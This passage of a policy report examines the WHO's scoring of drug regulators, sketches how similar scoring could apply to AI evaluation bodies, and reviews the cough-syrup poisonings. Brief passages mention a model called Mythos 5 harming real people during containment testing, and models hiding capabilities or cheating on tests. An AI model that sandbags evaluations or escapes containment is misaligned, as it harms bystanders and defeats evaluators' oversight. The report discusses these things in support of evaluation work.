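The manual's other example, about the overall regulatory system, contains a mistake. It lists four sub-indicators at level 1, seven at level 2, 27 at level 3 and 22 at level 4. It then gives 10 percent of the level 3 sub-indicators as 2.2, which it rounds to two. Ten percent of 27 is 2.7, so whoever did the sum probably used the 22 from level 4 instead. A regulator with three unfinished sub-indicators at level 3 would pass if the WHO rounded 2.7 to the nearest whole number and fail if the WHO rounded down, and the manual has a rounding rule only for amounts up to one.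 Assessors don't do this sum themselves, because the WHO's software calculates the level, but a regulator that used the manual to set its own targets could easily aim for the wrong number.

### One fact sheet: independence from industry

For sub-indicator RS02.04, for example, an assessor checks whether the regulator is independent of researchers, manufacturers, distributors and wholesalers, and of the system that buys medicines for the country. The WHO included this requirement partly because some regulators used to make vaccines themselves and so had to judge their own products.

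The assessor asks for an organizational chart of the national regulatory system, a chart of the regulator itself, and papers that define the mission and functions of each organization involved. The assessor uses them to check whether the regulator's duties include researching, making or distributing medical products. The charts also show whether the regulator ranks below an institution that does any of these things, which would make it hard for the regulator to refuse that institution's products.

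The fact sheet gives examples of what to look for. A manufacturer's laboratory must not run quality tests on the regulator's behalf. The committees that decide on products must not include or be influenced by experts who represent organizations with an interest in selling those products. If the health ministry buys medicines, the regulator must produce documents showing that it makes decisions independently of the purchasing office. The regulator may do its own research, as long as it does not conflict with its duty to regulate.

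A regulator scores "fully implemented" if it has documented evidence of its independence. If it has no such evidence, it scores "ongoing" if it can show that it has taken steps toward independence, and "not implemented" otherwise. The fact sheet defines "partially implemented" as having evidence of some steps to establish independence that is "not yet implemented". This definition contradicts the general rule, under which "partial" means complete but recent, and is hard to distinguish from "ongoing". Assessors could easily disagree about which of these two scores a regulator deserves, although the disagreement would not change its level.

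A zero on RS02.04 matters far more because the WHO places it at level 2 and does not let anyone mark it as inapplicable. A score of "not implemented" keeps the overall system at level 1 and, under the weakest-function rule, keeps the whole country there too. To reach level 2, a regulator must at least show steps toward independence, and to reach level 3 it must have documented evidence that it is independent.

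The evidence, however, is mostly about formal structure, such as an organizational chart showing that the regulator does not report to a vaccine factory. Such a chart can't show whether the regulator's director gives in when a minister calls about a favored company.

### From self-assessment to reassessment

The process is voluntary and starts with a letter from the country to the local WHO office. The WHO gets more requests than it can handle, so it chooses between them based partly on whether a country exports medical products, whether it is about to start buying its own medicines instead of getting them through the United Nations, and whether other countries might use its regulator as a reference. The WHO also expects evidence that the government is committed to paying for improvements.

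WHO staff usually make an introductory visit to explain the method and find out which institutions do what. The regulator then scores itself on every sub-indicator, justifies each score, uploads the evidence and drafts a first development plan. The WHO may run a workshop to help. This self-assessment gives the regulator a list of its weaknesses before outside assessors arrive, and many regulators have not gone further. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reported that 45 regulators in its region had scored themselves by August 2025, but only 15 had been formally assessed.

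The WHO or an outside expert then checks that the self-assessment is complete and that the evidence supports the scores. The two sides also agree on which sub-indicators do not apply, to avoid arguing about them later. If necessary, WHO staff visit again to see whether the regulator is ready. The regulator must supply the completed tool and its evidence at least 14 days before the formal visit, so that the assessors have time to read them.

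A standard formal visit lasts five days. For the first three days, the assessors interview staff and examine documents, and they meet every evening to compare notes. On the fourth day they agree on findings, draft their report and go through it with the regulator's senior managers, who can correct misunderstandings before a larger audience hears the results. On the last day they present the scores and the proposed plan. The WHO can also run all or part of the visit by video, which it began doing during the COVID-19 pandemic. It expects video to make little or no difference to the quality of the assessment, but gives no evidence for this in the manual.

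Assessors are supposed to discuss scores openly with the regulator and seek agreement. If assessors disagree among themselves, the team leader decides. If the regulator objects to a score and the team keeps it, the team has to explain why. The regulator then has 20 working days to comment on the draft report and can submit new evidence that may change the result, including proof that it has since closed a gap. The WHO aims to issue the final report within 180 days of the visit.

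The institutional development plan normally covers two to three years. The assessors must make at least one recommendation for each sub-indicator that is not fully implemented. The plan lists activities to carry out these recommendations, with deadlines, responsible officials, estimated costs and possible sources of funding. The regulator owns the plan and must carry it out, though the WHO acknowledges that most countries need outside help. WHO staff make follow-up visits to check progress and update the plan.

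The WHO reassesses regulators at level 3 or above every three to seven years, sooner where it sees more risk. A new law, a reorganization or a serious incident can also prompt a visit. A regulator can therefore lose its level if its government later neglects it.

### Who does the scoring and who checks it

A WHO staff member leads each formal assessment, working with a team of WHO staff and experts from other countries' regulators. The WHO keeps a roster of qualified assessors, who must pass a training course and renew their certificate after two years. In a simple regulatory system, one assessor may be enough to cover a function, but a complex system may need two. The experts from other regulators know from experience what a good inspection looks like. Regulators preparing for their own assessment can also come along as observers and learn from the team.

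The WHO pays for the team's travel, and the country provides its staff's time and any equipment the assessment requires. Closing the gaps takes much longer and needs its own budget. Funders of the wider program have included the Gates Foundation, the vaccine alliance Gavi, UNICEF and the US FDA.

Assessors declare their interests and sign a confidentiality agreement. Nobody who has given the regulator technical support or advice, including WHO staff, should join the team that formally assesses it. The regulator sees the list of assessors at least 30 working days ahead and can object to anyone who is not a WHO employee.

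These rules cover individuals' conflicts of interest, but the WHO itself helps a regulator prepare, scores it, and then hears any complaint about the score. A regulator that disputes an assessment led by WHO headquarters can appeal through the WHO's country office. A WHO director must reply within 60 days and may ask a temporary committee for advice. Appeals against assessments led by a regional office, usually those of regulators at levels 1 and 2, follow that region's own procedure.

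The WHO has since added an outside check, an advisory group of 20 experts from all six WHO regions, according to the WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Regulatory Systems Strengthening (TAG-RSS)*. The group advises on whether an assessment's findings support the WHO's recommendation to list a regulator at level 3 or 4, or to remove it. This should make it harder for the WHO to promote a regulator to keep good relations with its government. But the group does not rescore the regulator, and a regulator that thinks its level 2 result was too low can still only appeal.

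The WHO publishes the results of regulators that reach level 3 or 4, but it keeps the detailed reports confidential unless the country agrees to share them, because it considers the information the country's property. Confidentiality probably makes weaker regulators more willing to take part and more candid when they do. The drawback is that a foreign government can look up a regulator's level but cannot see which sub-indicators it failed without the regulator's consent.

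### Where countries stand

In April 2022, 56 of the WHO's 194 member states were at level 3 or 4, 40 were at level 2 and 98 were at level 1. That was only six more at level 3 or 4 than Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues counted, and both counts include estimates.

The WHO's public *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (August 24, 2026) covers regulators that the WHO has assessed at level 3 or 4 with the GBT. A regulator can have a strong reputation without a GBT result. The WHO's *List of transitional WLAs*, an older, interim roster of trusted regulators, includes Tanzania's regulator because of its level 3 result for medicines and Viet Nam's because of its level 3 result for vaccines, while the FDA and its British counterpart qualify on other grounds.

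Recent progress is easiest to follow in Africa. The WHO Regional Office for Africa counted two regulators at level 3 in 2018 and seven in 2025. Ethiopia joined them in October 2025 and Mozambique in August 2026. Egypt, which belongs to another WHO region, brings the continent's total to ten, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. Mozambique was among the first countries to reach level 3 after a review by the new advisory group.

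Ghana took six years to rise from level 1 to level 3, and Zimbabwe took about three, from 2021 to 2024, according to *Africa's Regulatory Transformation* (2026), an article by the consultancy Sathguru. The scoring rules may help explain Zimbabwe's pace. A regulator can be at level 1 because it does almost nothing, or because it does nearly everything but lacks one basic item, and the second kind can rise quickly once it adds that item. The overall level doesn't distinguish between the two, so anyone planning to help a regulator needs the detailed scores.

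Zimbabwe has also sought level 4, the top level. Kuda Pembere, a Zimbabwean journalist, reported that a WHO team would assess the country's regulator from April 27 to May 1, 2026, and Sathguru's *Regulatory Spotlight* reports that it reached level 4. But the WHO's August announcement about Mozambique lists Zimbabwe only among the countries that have reached level 3.

South Africa reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022, and a WHO reassessment confirmed that it still met the standard as of August 18, 2026, according to its regulator, SAHPRA (2026). South Africa was assessed as a country that produces vaccines, whereas Mozambique's result covers medicines and imported vaccines. The WHO adjusts each assessment to what the country does. For instance, it may leave out factory inspections if a country has no factories and its regulator relies on other countries' inspections of imports. Two regulators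 at level 3 may therefore have passed different tests, so a government that wants to rely on one should check which products and functions its level covers.

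## Scoring an AI evaluation body by the WHO method

No organization scores AI evaluation bodies the way the WHO scores drug regulators. Doing so would require deciding what functions such a body performs, writing sub-indicators for each, and deciding what evidence earns full marks. The six functions below are an illustration, and no one has adopted them as a standard.

| Function | What the body must be able to do | Counterpart in the GBT |
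|---|---|---|
| Model access | Get the right version of a model, early enough and for long enough | None |
| Pre-release evaluation | Measure capabilities and test safeguards before launch | Registration and marketing authorization |
| Inspection of developers' safety practice | Check whether a developer does what its safety policy promises | Inspection |
| Incident monitoring | Collect and investigate reports of harm and near misses | Vigilance |
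| Secure test facilities | Run dangerous models without leaks or escapes | Laboratory testing |
| Reporting and advice | Explain results to ministers, developers and the public | None |

Drug regulators don't need a separate function for access because companies that want approval submit a dossier. They also have less need for an advice function, since refusing approval keeps a drug off the market even if no one reads the reasons. Most AI evaluation bodies, however, can influence events only through what they report.

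The GBT's overall section, which covers laws, governance, staff and money, would need few changes. The example below omits it to keep the arithmetic short. As with medicines, the assessor would score the country's whole system, so if the national cybersecurity agency collects incident reports, the assessor would examine its work too.

### Writing the sub-indicators

A sub-indicator is useful only if two assessors who see the same evidence are likely to give it the same score. The table has three examples for each of two functions.

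| Function | Sub-indicator | Level | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The body has a legal power to obtain a model before release | 2 | The law, the procedure for using it, and a register of requests and replies |
| Model access | Access is deep and long enough for the planned tests | 3 | Access agreements, versions supplied, working days allowed, and requests that developers turned down |
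| Model access | The body reports refusals and delays to parliament or a similar overseer | 3 | Past reports, checked against the register |
| Pre-release evaluation | Evaluators set the objective, tests and scoring rules before they start | 2 | Dated protocols from recent evaluations, compared with the final reports |
| Pre-release evaluation | Evaluators draw out the model's full ability and check for broken tests and cheating | 3 | Scores before and after they improved the prompts and tools, and logs that the assessor picks |
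| Pre-release evaluation | Developers cannot change the findings | 3 | Contract terms on publication, drafts with developers' comments, and staff declarations of interest |

The item on reporting refusals addresses an existing gap in the UK. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), nothing there requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model before release. In September 2026 the public learned from the press that UK AISI had not received a model before its release.

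The items on protocols and elicitation follow the international network's first guidance. According to UK AISI, it covers how to keep scores comparable, with attention to the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria used to score them. It also covers repeated rounds of elicitation, logs and common debugging problems. The network wrote the guidance as advice for third-party evaluators, so an assessor would have to turn its recommendations into requirements with a pass mark.

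The item on developers' influence draws on the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks every frontier AI company to let outside evaluators work inside it. These evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on what they find. AI companies should not own or govern them, or have other significant business with them. A public body easily meets the ownership condition, but it will find it harder to keep editorial control if it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

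Each sub-indicator would also need a fact sheet that defines the four scores. The wording matters for the sub-indicator on legal power because the WHO's general rules require consistent practice over time for full marks. A body that always obtains models by agreement would never use its legal power and so could never get full marks for having it. A series of formal requests that developers answered on time should therefore be enough for full marks, without a fine or a court case.

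### A worked score

Suppose an evaluation body's six functions have 40 sub-indicators at levels 1 and 2, and the body fully implements 39 of them. The exception is the legal power to obtain a model, which its country's law does not provide. Developers have so far agreed to every request, so the body does well on the more advanced access items.

| Function | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Points | Result |
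|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | 8 of 8 fully implemented | 9 of 10 fully implemented, 1 ongoing | 17.25 of 18 | Level 3 |
| Model access | 4 of 5 fully implemented, 1 not implemented | 5 of 5 fully implemented | 9 of 10 | Level 1 |
| The other four | 27 of 27 fully implemented | Enough for level 3 | Not needed here | Level 3 |

Pre-release evaluation reaches level 3 because exactly 90 percent of its level 3 items are complete and the last is under way. Pre-release evaluation and model access together earn 26.25 of 28 points, or 94 percent. But the WHO allows no "not implemented" item at level 2, so model access, which has one, stays at level 1. The body's overall level is that of its weakest function, so it is also at level 1.

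The country then passes an access law. The assessor scores the item "partial" because the body now has the full power but has not yet used it. Level 2 allows 5 percent of items to be unfinished. For the five model access items, that is 0.25, which the WHO rounds up to one, so model access rises to level 2 even though 20 percent of its items are unfinished. Across all six functions, one item out of 40 is unfinished, or 2.5 percent, so the body also rises to level 2.

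It can't reach level 3 until every item at levels 1 and 2 is fully implemented. Once the body has a record of using the law, model access reaches level 3. The body as a whole also reaches level 3 if it has a plan to finish the last item in pre-release evaluation within a year. The two functions now average 97 percent, less than four points higher than at the start, while the body has gone from the lowest level to the second highest.

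The example also exposes a loophole in the general rules. A draft bill might count as "ongoing", and an ongoing item counts the same as a partial one toward level 2. The body could then rise a level before the law passed, or even if it never did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that a proposed Frontier AI Bill in the UK would make evaluation mandatory, but that no such law had passed as of early 2026. A fact sheet for AI should therefore give no credit for a bill.

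### Should the weakest function decide the level?

There is a good case for keeping the WHO's rule, because several of the functions depend on one another and an average would hide a failure in one of them. A body that cannot obtain a model has nothing to evaluate, however good its staff. Poor containment can do harm even when the tests are well designed, as UK AISI found when Mythos 5 affected real people during testing.

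Under this rule, UK AISI and its American counterpart would stay at level 1, the same level as a newly opened body, because both rely on voluntary access and would score zero for legal power. If legal power were moved from level 2 to level 3, they could reach level 2 by meeting all the other requirements at levels 1 and 2. Whoever assigns items to levels would therefore largely decide which institutes look competent, and governments would argue over those assignments for political as well as technical reasons.

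The rule also assumes that every country needs every function, which is mostly reasonable for medicines because people take them everywhere. But a small country may decide to test only open-weight models, in which case it doesn't need the power to demand unreleased ones.

The WHO does not always emphasize a regulator's overall level. After a self-assessment, the responsible WHO officer may withhold this level to avoid discouraging the regulator, although a formal assessment always ends with one. For regulators that want to become WHO-Listed Authorities, whose work others may use as a reference, the WHO's *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities* provides for evaluating performance in each function.

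A tool for scoring AI evaluation bodies could apply the weakest-function rule to each task instead of to the whole body. Testing an open-weight model requires evaluation, secure facilities and reporting, and testing an unreleased model also requires access. Before its country passed the access law, the invented body would have been at level 3 for testing open-weight models and level 1 for testing unreleased ones. Those two scores would be more useful to a foreign government than a single level 1, and a high score for evaluation still could not offset a low score for access.

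### What existing scorecards measure

Researchers have begun to score governments on AI, but they score countries and policies rather than evaluation bodies. The largest recent effort is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November 2026. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors included staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and the French nonprofit SaferAI.

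The report covers 24 countries, of which 13 are high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer. It assesses each on six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no items. It uses public information up to August 31, 2026, and counts enforcement and other actions only from January 2024 onward. For each indicator, a country gets one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest). As in the GBT, the tier depends on whether the country meets particular conditions, not on an average. The report gives no country totals or rankings.

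Countries did best on institutions and organization, where 51 percent of results were in the top two tiers, which the researchers treat as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". For technical safety and evaluation, the figure was 34 percent. Within that dimension, 11 countries reached the top two tiers for safety research, but only five did for the ability to control how AI is deployed. Fewer than 40 percent of countries reached those tiers for red-teaming and related testing, and only six did for incident reporting, which belongs to another dimension. Governments have evidently found it easier to create institutions and standards than to test models or learn from accidents.

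These results are weaker evidence about public evaluation bodies than they seem. A country gets the second-highest tier for red-teaming if domestic institutions have published one set of results from attacking a model and another from testing a whole system or agent. The eligible sources include companies' own model documentation, so a country with a leading developer could earn this tier without a government evaluator. The researchers also record a "No" when they find no evidence of an arrangement, though they acknowledge that it may exist. This puts governments at a disadvantage if they are secretive or their websites are hard to search. The report excludes military uses. A published safety benchmark counts in a country's favor, and the Beijing institute has published one, so the lead writers were partly assessing work like their own.

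An earlier Chinese-led project, the AGILE Index, assessed more than 40 countries on 43 indicators and sorted them into four profiles, from "all-round leaders" to "foundation seekers". The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* reports that high-income countries are more than 40 percentage points ahead of middle-income ones in capacity to implement regulation. It also reports that countries with public data on AI governance score markedly higher, and concludes that transparency drives progress. That may be true, but an index that relies on public data would tend to give those countries higher scores even if it were not.

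*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) has the narrower aim of scoring a country's official AI policies, including laws, strategies, budgets and guidance, as they stood on a given date. It is designed around the EU and seven countries, including the United States, China and the UK. Its 25 criteria fall into five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic effects. For each sub-criterion, the evaluator gives a score from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cites the provision that supports it.

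Two of the framework's criteria apply directly to an evaluation body. The first covers red-teaming and auditing, including whether reviewers have enough independence and access and whether a bad result leads to a fix. The second covers institutional capacity, including a body's mandate, staff, expertise and funding. But each category makes up 20 percent of the total score, divided equally among its criteria, so red-teaming and auditing counts for only 4 percent and institutional capacity for 3.3 percent. A country that scored 1 on both and 5 on everything else would score 4.7 out of 5 overall, even though gaps like these could keep it at the bottom level under the WHO's rule. Prabhakar and colleagues recognize this danger and advise readers to start with the category results.

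The framework has not yet been used to score any country in full. The only example given is for legal force, where the EU's and Korea's AI laws would each get a 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get a 2. The framework assesses what policies provide on paper, not whether anyone enforces them.

Even so, two of their rules would improve an AI version of the GBT. Evaluators mark an item "not scorable" if they can't determine whether a provision exists, and report what share of the items they could score. They also score independently before discussing their differences, and publish a measure of how far they agreed. If assessors often disagreed about what counts as adequate elicitation, for example, the low agreement would be a sign that the fact sheet needed rewriting.

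### Judging skill, and discouraging gaming

Documents are weak evidence of skill. A body may have excellent protocols and still fail to notice that a model is hiding what it can do. This is a serious limitation of both AI scorecards, which rely entirely on documents. The WHO's assessors also interview staff and can watch inspectors at work. An AI assessor could sit in on an evaluation or rerun part of an old one. Better still, the assessor could give the evaluators a model with a hidden ability and see whether they find it.

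Secrecy will limit such checks. A government is unlikely to show foreign assessors its test questions on biological weapons, and some American tests are classified. Assessors with security clearance could examine part of this work. The rest would have to remain "not scorable", which is more accurate than scoring it zero or passing it unchecked.

A government may also game a public score by passing whatever reforms it counts, whether or not they improve anything. The WHO limits the temptation by publishing levels instead of a ranking and by withholding full marks until the regulator has a record of practice. For AI, assessors should also choose which evaluations to examine, so that the body can't prepare a few good ones for them. These measures make it harder to reach the next level through changes on paper alone, but there is still an incentive to do just enough to reach it.

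### How often the criteria need revision

The GBT changes slowly. The latest release the WHO lists for medicines and vaccines is revision VI, version 1, published in November 2018, before any of today's AI evaluation bodies existed. AI criteria go out of date much faster. The network completed its first guidance only in July 2026, and its members already plan to work on further practices for agents. UK AISI stopped leaving internet access on by default after the Mythos 5 tests, so a fact sheet that accepted its earlier practice would have been out of date almost immediately.

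The WHO issues a new revision of the GBT when it changes a function, indicator or sub-indicator, but only a new version when it changes the fact sheets alone. A tool for scoring AI evaluation bodies could follow the same system, keeping its sub-indicators for a few years and updating its fact sheets often. The sub-indicators would then need to describe lasting duties. For example, a requirement to replace tests that have become too easy for models will stay sensible for longer than a requirement to use a particular benchmark.

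A reasonable schedule would be to revise the fact sheets every six months and the sub-indicators every two years. The bodies also change quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that UK AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest annual reassessment, with an extra one after a major legal or institutional change, which seems right for AI evaluation bodies too. The WHO could hardly visit all its member states every year, but there are far fewer AI evaluation bodies. Annual visits would still take staff away from testing, so in most years a short update on what has changed could replace the visit. Each result should include the version of the tool, because a body may lose a level when the criteria get stricter even if its work has not deteriorated.

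### Who could act as referee

The WHO's assessments of drug regulators are influential because almost every government belongs to the WHO and because its vetting of vaccines depends partly on those assessments. Several organizations could play this role for AI, but none has both advantages. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes competing efforts by the G7, the EU, the United States and the UN as a "cacophony". It adds that governments do not want to rely on companies' claims or on classified American assessments.

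The international network has the most relevant expertise. Its members run evaluations, have tested models together and have started to agree on methods. But it has only ten members, not including China, and they would be grading themselves and one another. The network is better suited to writing the criteria than to awarding the levels.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has long reviewed its members' policies. It also maintains a database of national AI policies and has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It could supply a permanent staff and a review procedure that doesn't depend on any one AI institute. But it would have to borrow technical assessors, and China and India are not members.

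A UN body would have the broadest membership. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which issued a preliminary report in July 2026, but the panel assesses the science and does not inspect institutions. In its report on an expert discussion about how to reach scientific agreement on AI's risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that including more countries makes a process slower and its purpose less clear. It also noted that requiring peer-reviewed research excludes the latest information from companies. Both problems would be worse for a referee that had to examine unpublished tests of new models. The UN may also face competition from a World AI Cooperation Organization, since governments held a ceremony in Shanghai in July 2026 to sign the agreement establishing it.

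The same choice between expertise and breadth comes up when deciding who should write standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could take part: the governments that signed a declaration at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, those governments plus China, and a group open to all countries. A maturity tool written by the Seoul group alone would probably be ready soonest, but other countries would have less reason to accept its results.

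Peer review could begin without a new organization. Two or three evaluation bodies would send staff to assess another, as European medicines agencies do, using criteria agreed by the network. Peers understand the work, and governments that already share secrets could give each other's assessors more access to it. The main risk is that assessors will be lenient because their own bodies will be assessed the following year. The OECD could reduce that risk by choosing the teams, adding an outside member to each and publishing the level the assessed body reached on each task. Although this would not amount to a WHO for AI, a few governments could start it within a year, and others could join after seeing how strict the first reviews were.

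## Testing whether a high score means good performance

The WHO designed the GBT to assess a regulator's inputs, processes and intended outputs. It wasn't designed to assess whether the medicine in pharmacies is safe or how quickly unsafe medicine is noticed. A regulator with good inputs and processes may well get good results, but only evidence from outside the tool can confirm that. One source of this evidence is a series of poisonings from children's syrups that began in 2022.

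### The poisoned syrups

Diethylene glycol is an industrial chemical found in antifreeze and brake fluid. Some manufacturers or their suppliers substitute it for glycerin or propylene glycol, the safe but more expensive solvents in medicinal syrups. The body turns diethylene glycol into an acid that destroys the kidneys. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* counts at least 15 major outbreaks of poisoning since 1937, when 107 people died in the United States. Laboratories can detect the chemical, so an outbreak usually means that a manufacturer skipped a test and no regulator noticed.

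An importer brought a shipment of syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals into The Gambia on June 21, 2022. On July 26, a children's kidney specialist warned the health ministry of an unusual number of kidney failures. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ministry had counted 30 deaths by August 12 and 66 by September 29. The ministry advised the public to stop using paracetamol syrup on September 7 and promethazine syrup on September 16, and it suspended imports from Maiden on October 4, ten weeks after the doctor's warning.

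Tests by the ministry and the WHO found diethylene glycol and a related poison in four Maiden products. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) later compared 63 of the sick children with 258 healthy children from the same villages. Caregivers reported that 59 percent of the sick children and 6 percent of the healthy children had taken the suspect syrups. Many parents could not remember what they had given, so the true share among the sick children may be higher.

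The Gambian and Indian regulators both failed. The Point reported that a Gambian presidential task force put the number of deaths at 70 and found that nobody had registered the syrups with the country's Medicines Control Agency, although the rules require this before import. According to The Tribune, India's central regulator told the WHO that control samples from Maiden contained no lethal contaminants. The Indian government also cited a media report that blamed the deaths on *E. coli* bacteria, an explanation The Wire traced to a junior employee of the Gambian agency.

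Uzbekistan's outbreak, which became public in December 2022, also involved Indian syrup, from Marion Biotech. An Uzbek court convicted 23 people in 2024 over the deaths of 68 children. Prosecutors said the importer had paid officials about $33,000 to skip a mandatory test. Uzbekistan therefore had a rule that could have stopped the syrup.

In Indonesia, where more than 200 children died, local companies made the syrups. A trader had sold an industrial chemical as propylene glycol, and the drug maker Afi Farma used it without proper testing. The national regulator, BPOM, left such tests to manufacturers. It also did not control imports of propylene glycol, which entered the country as an ordinary industrial good.

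From June 2023, India required a government laboratory to test cough syrups before export. The rule did not cover syrups sold in India, where children died in 2025 in an outbreak linked to contaminated syrup. *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported at least 20 deaths, and South First later reported at least 23. The WHO detected signs of the outbreak on September 30, eight days before India's regulator notified it of contamination in three products. The regulator halted production, recalled the syrups and said that none had been exported.

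### What the ratings covered

Two of the four countries where children died had a good rating from the WHO, but only for vaccines.

| Outbreak | Deaths | Where the syrup was made | WHO rating of the country's regulator at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia, 2022 | 66 to 70 | India | Below level 3 |
| Uzbekistan, 2022 | 68 | India | Below level 3 for medicines |
| Indonesia, 2022 | More than 200 | Indonesia | Level 3 for vaccines |
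| India, 2025 | At least 23 | India | Level 3 for vaccines |

Indonesia had held its rating since 2019, according to the WHO's *Performance Evaluation Report* on BPOM. India passed a WHO assessment for vaccines in 2017, before it exported the syrups that reached The Gambia and Uzbekistan. The WHO confirmed India at level 3 in 2024. The Gambia was not among the ten African countries at level 3 when Mozambique joined the group, according to a WHO announcement. Kazakhstan became the first country in Central Asia to reach level 3 for medicines in April 2026, according to the WHO (2026), so Uzbekistan cannot have reached it before then.

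A vaccine manufacturer can apply for WHO prequalification, which opens the way to sales through UN agencies, only if its home regulator meets the required standard. Vaccine ratings are therefore common among exporters. WHO's *Regulatory Agencies* lists the requirements, which include regular factory inspections, a national control laboratory and the release of each batch. Cough syrups do not go through batch release. In India, state governments license and inspect most drug factories, so an assessment of how the country oversees a small number of vaccine makers is weak evidence of how well it oversees the thousands of companies that make ordinary medicines.

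The WHO therefore did not certify the regulators that let these syrups through. But the outbreaks do not show that the ratings work, either. No poisoning on this list occurred in a country with a level 3 rating for medicines, but that could easily be luck, because there were very few such countries in 2022. Devex counted nine countries at level 3 early that year, of which only four had ratings that covered medicines.

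The cases show why a buyer should check which products a rating covers. A health ministry that imports syrup could wrongly treat a rating for vaccines as reassurance about the syrup.

### Studies of maturity and outcomes

Better evidence would come from studies that compare regulators' levels with approval times, the quality of medicines on sale or how quickly regulators find bad ones. Few such studies exist, and none of those below shows that a higher level leads to better results.

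*Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* examines African regulators that have reached level 3 to identify their best practices. This is useful to regulators that want to improve, but a study of only level 3 regulators cannot establish that they perform better than the rest, since regulators at level 1 or 2 may have many of the same practices.

Reviews of substandard and falsified medicines tend to assume that a high score means good performance. *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa* reports that nearly 84 percent of African regulators are below level 3 and argues that this leaves their countries more exposed to bad medicines. The argument is plausible, but the 84 percent figure doesn't measure the quality of the medicines in those countries. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* notes that only 18 African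 countries had gone through an official WHO assessment as of 2024, so a statistical study of the region would have to use that small group or include countries that scored themselves.

Researchers also have trouble getting the data. *Worldwide Assessment of Low- and Middle-Income Countries' Regulatory Preparedness* used GBT results from 2016 to 2020 to study whether regulators were ready to approve products in an emergency. Countries had supplied the results on condition that the WHO would not share anything traceable to them. This confidentiality encourages regulators to be candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the scores against performance, for example by comparing a country's inspection scores with the quality of the medicines in its pharmacies.

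Even with open data, the comparison would be difficult. Richer countries have both better-staffed regulators and better medicines, but the staffing may not be why the medicines are better. The WHO also favors countries whose governments are committed to reform, and those governments may be improving their hospitals and customs services too. Reports of bad medicines are a misleading measure because a regulator that starts looking will find more of them. A country's problem could appear to grow in its first years at level 3 because its laboratory had begun to work.

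A sound study would avoid this by having buyers pose as ordinary customers, buy random samples of medicines from pharmacies and send them to an independent laboratory. Researchers would do this in several countries before and after each moved up a level, and over the same years in similar countries that did not. They could also measure how long each regulator took to withdraw a product after the first warning. The WHO is well placed to organize the study because it has the scores and could publish the results without naming countries.

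### Form without function

An agency can meet all of an assessor's requirements on paper and still not do its job. In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue that governments often copy the laws, organizational charts and procedures of successful agencies elsewhere without acquiring the ability to do the work. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after the way a harmless snake gains protection by having the colors of a venomous one. Donors and citizens see a familiar structure and keep supporting the agency, which reduces the pressure to make it function.

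Mimicry requires that an agency's appearance earn it support or trust that its work does not justify. An agency that lacks the money or staff to inspect factories, and says so openly, is weak but is not mimicking.

The Gambia's Medicines Control Agency fits part of this description. The country had a medicines law, an agency to enforce it and a rule that importers must register every product. The law also required a national quality control laboratory. *Gov't urged to establish medical quality control lab* (Jaw, 2023) reports that after the deaths, the task force urged the government to set up a working one. The syrups had reached pharmacies unregistered and without being tested in such a laboratory.

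The two Gambian inquiries disagreed about what this meant. A parliamentary committee concluded that the importer "had followed all regulations", according to The Voice's *Parliament releases report on AKI that killed 70 children*. It also wanted the agency to ensure that all imported medicines are properly registered, according to the BBC's *Maiden Pharmaceuticals*. The task force later found that the syrups were unregistered and blamed the agency's leaders. The government dismissed the agency's executive director and deputy in July 2023, according to Njie (2023) in *Gov't sacks MCA executive director amid AKI report*. If the task force was right, an importer could satisfy officials and a parliamentary inquiry without meeting the main legal requirement, which is close to what Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe.

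The evidence is weaker that appearances earned the agency undeserved support. Bastani and colleagues emphasize that poor countries may lack the people and money to test imports, and an agency without a laboratory could fail for that reason alone. The task force also found that the agency's leaders had abdicated their duties, which suggests neglect. Undeserved support, scarce resources and neglect probably all played a part.

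The GBT did not overrate The Gambia. The WHO had never put the country at level 3, and an assessor who asked for test results from a laboratory that did not exist would have given that item a low score. Evidence that mimicry can produce a misleadingly high score would require a regulator that held a high level for a product and then failed badly in regulating it, and none of the syrup cases meets that condition. Uzbekistan suggests how this could happen, though, because an assessor who read the testing rule and a file of past certificates might not discover that officials were selling exemptions.

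### How the WHO tests performance

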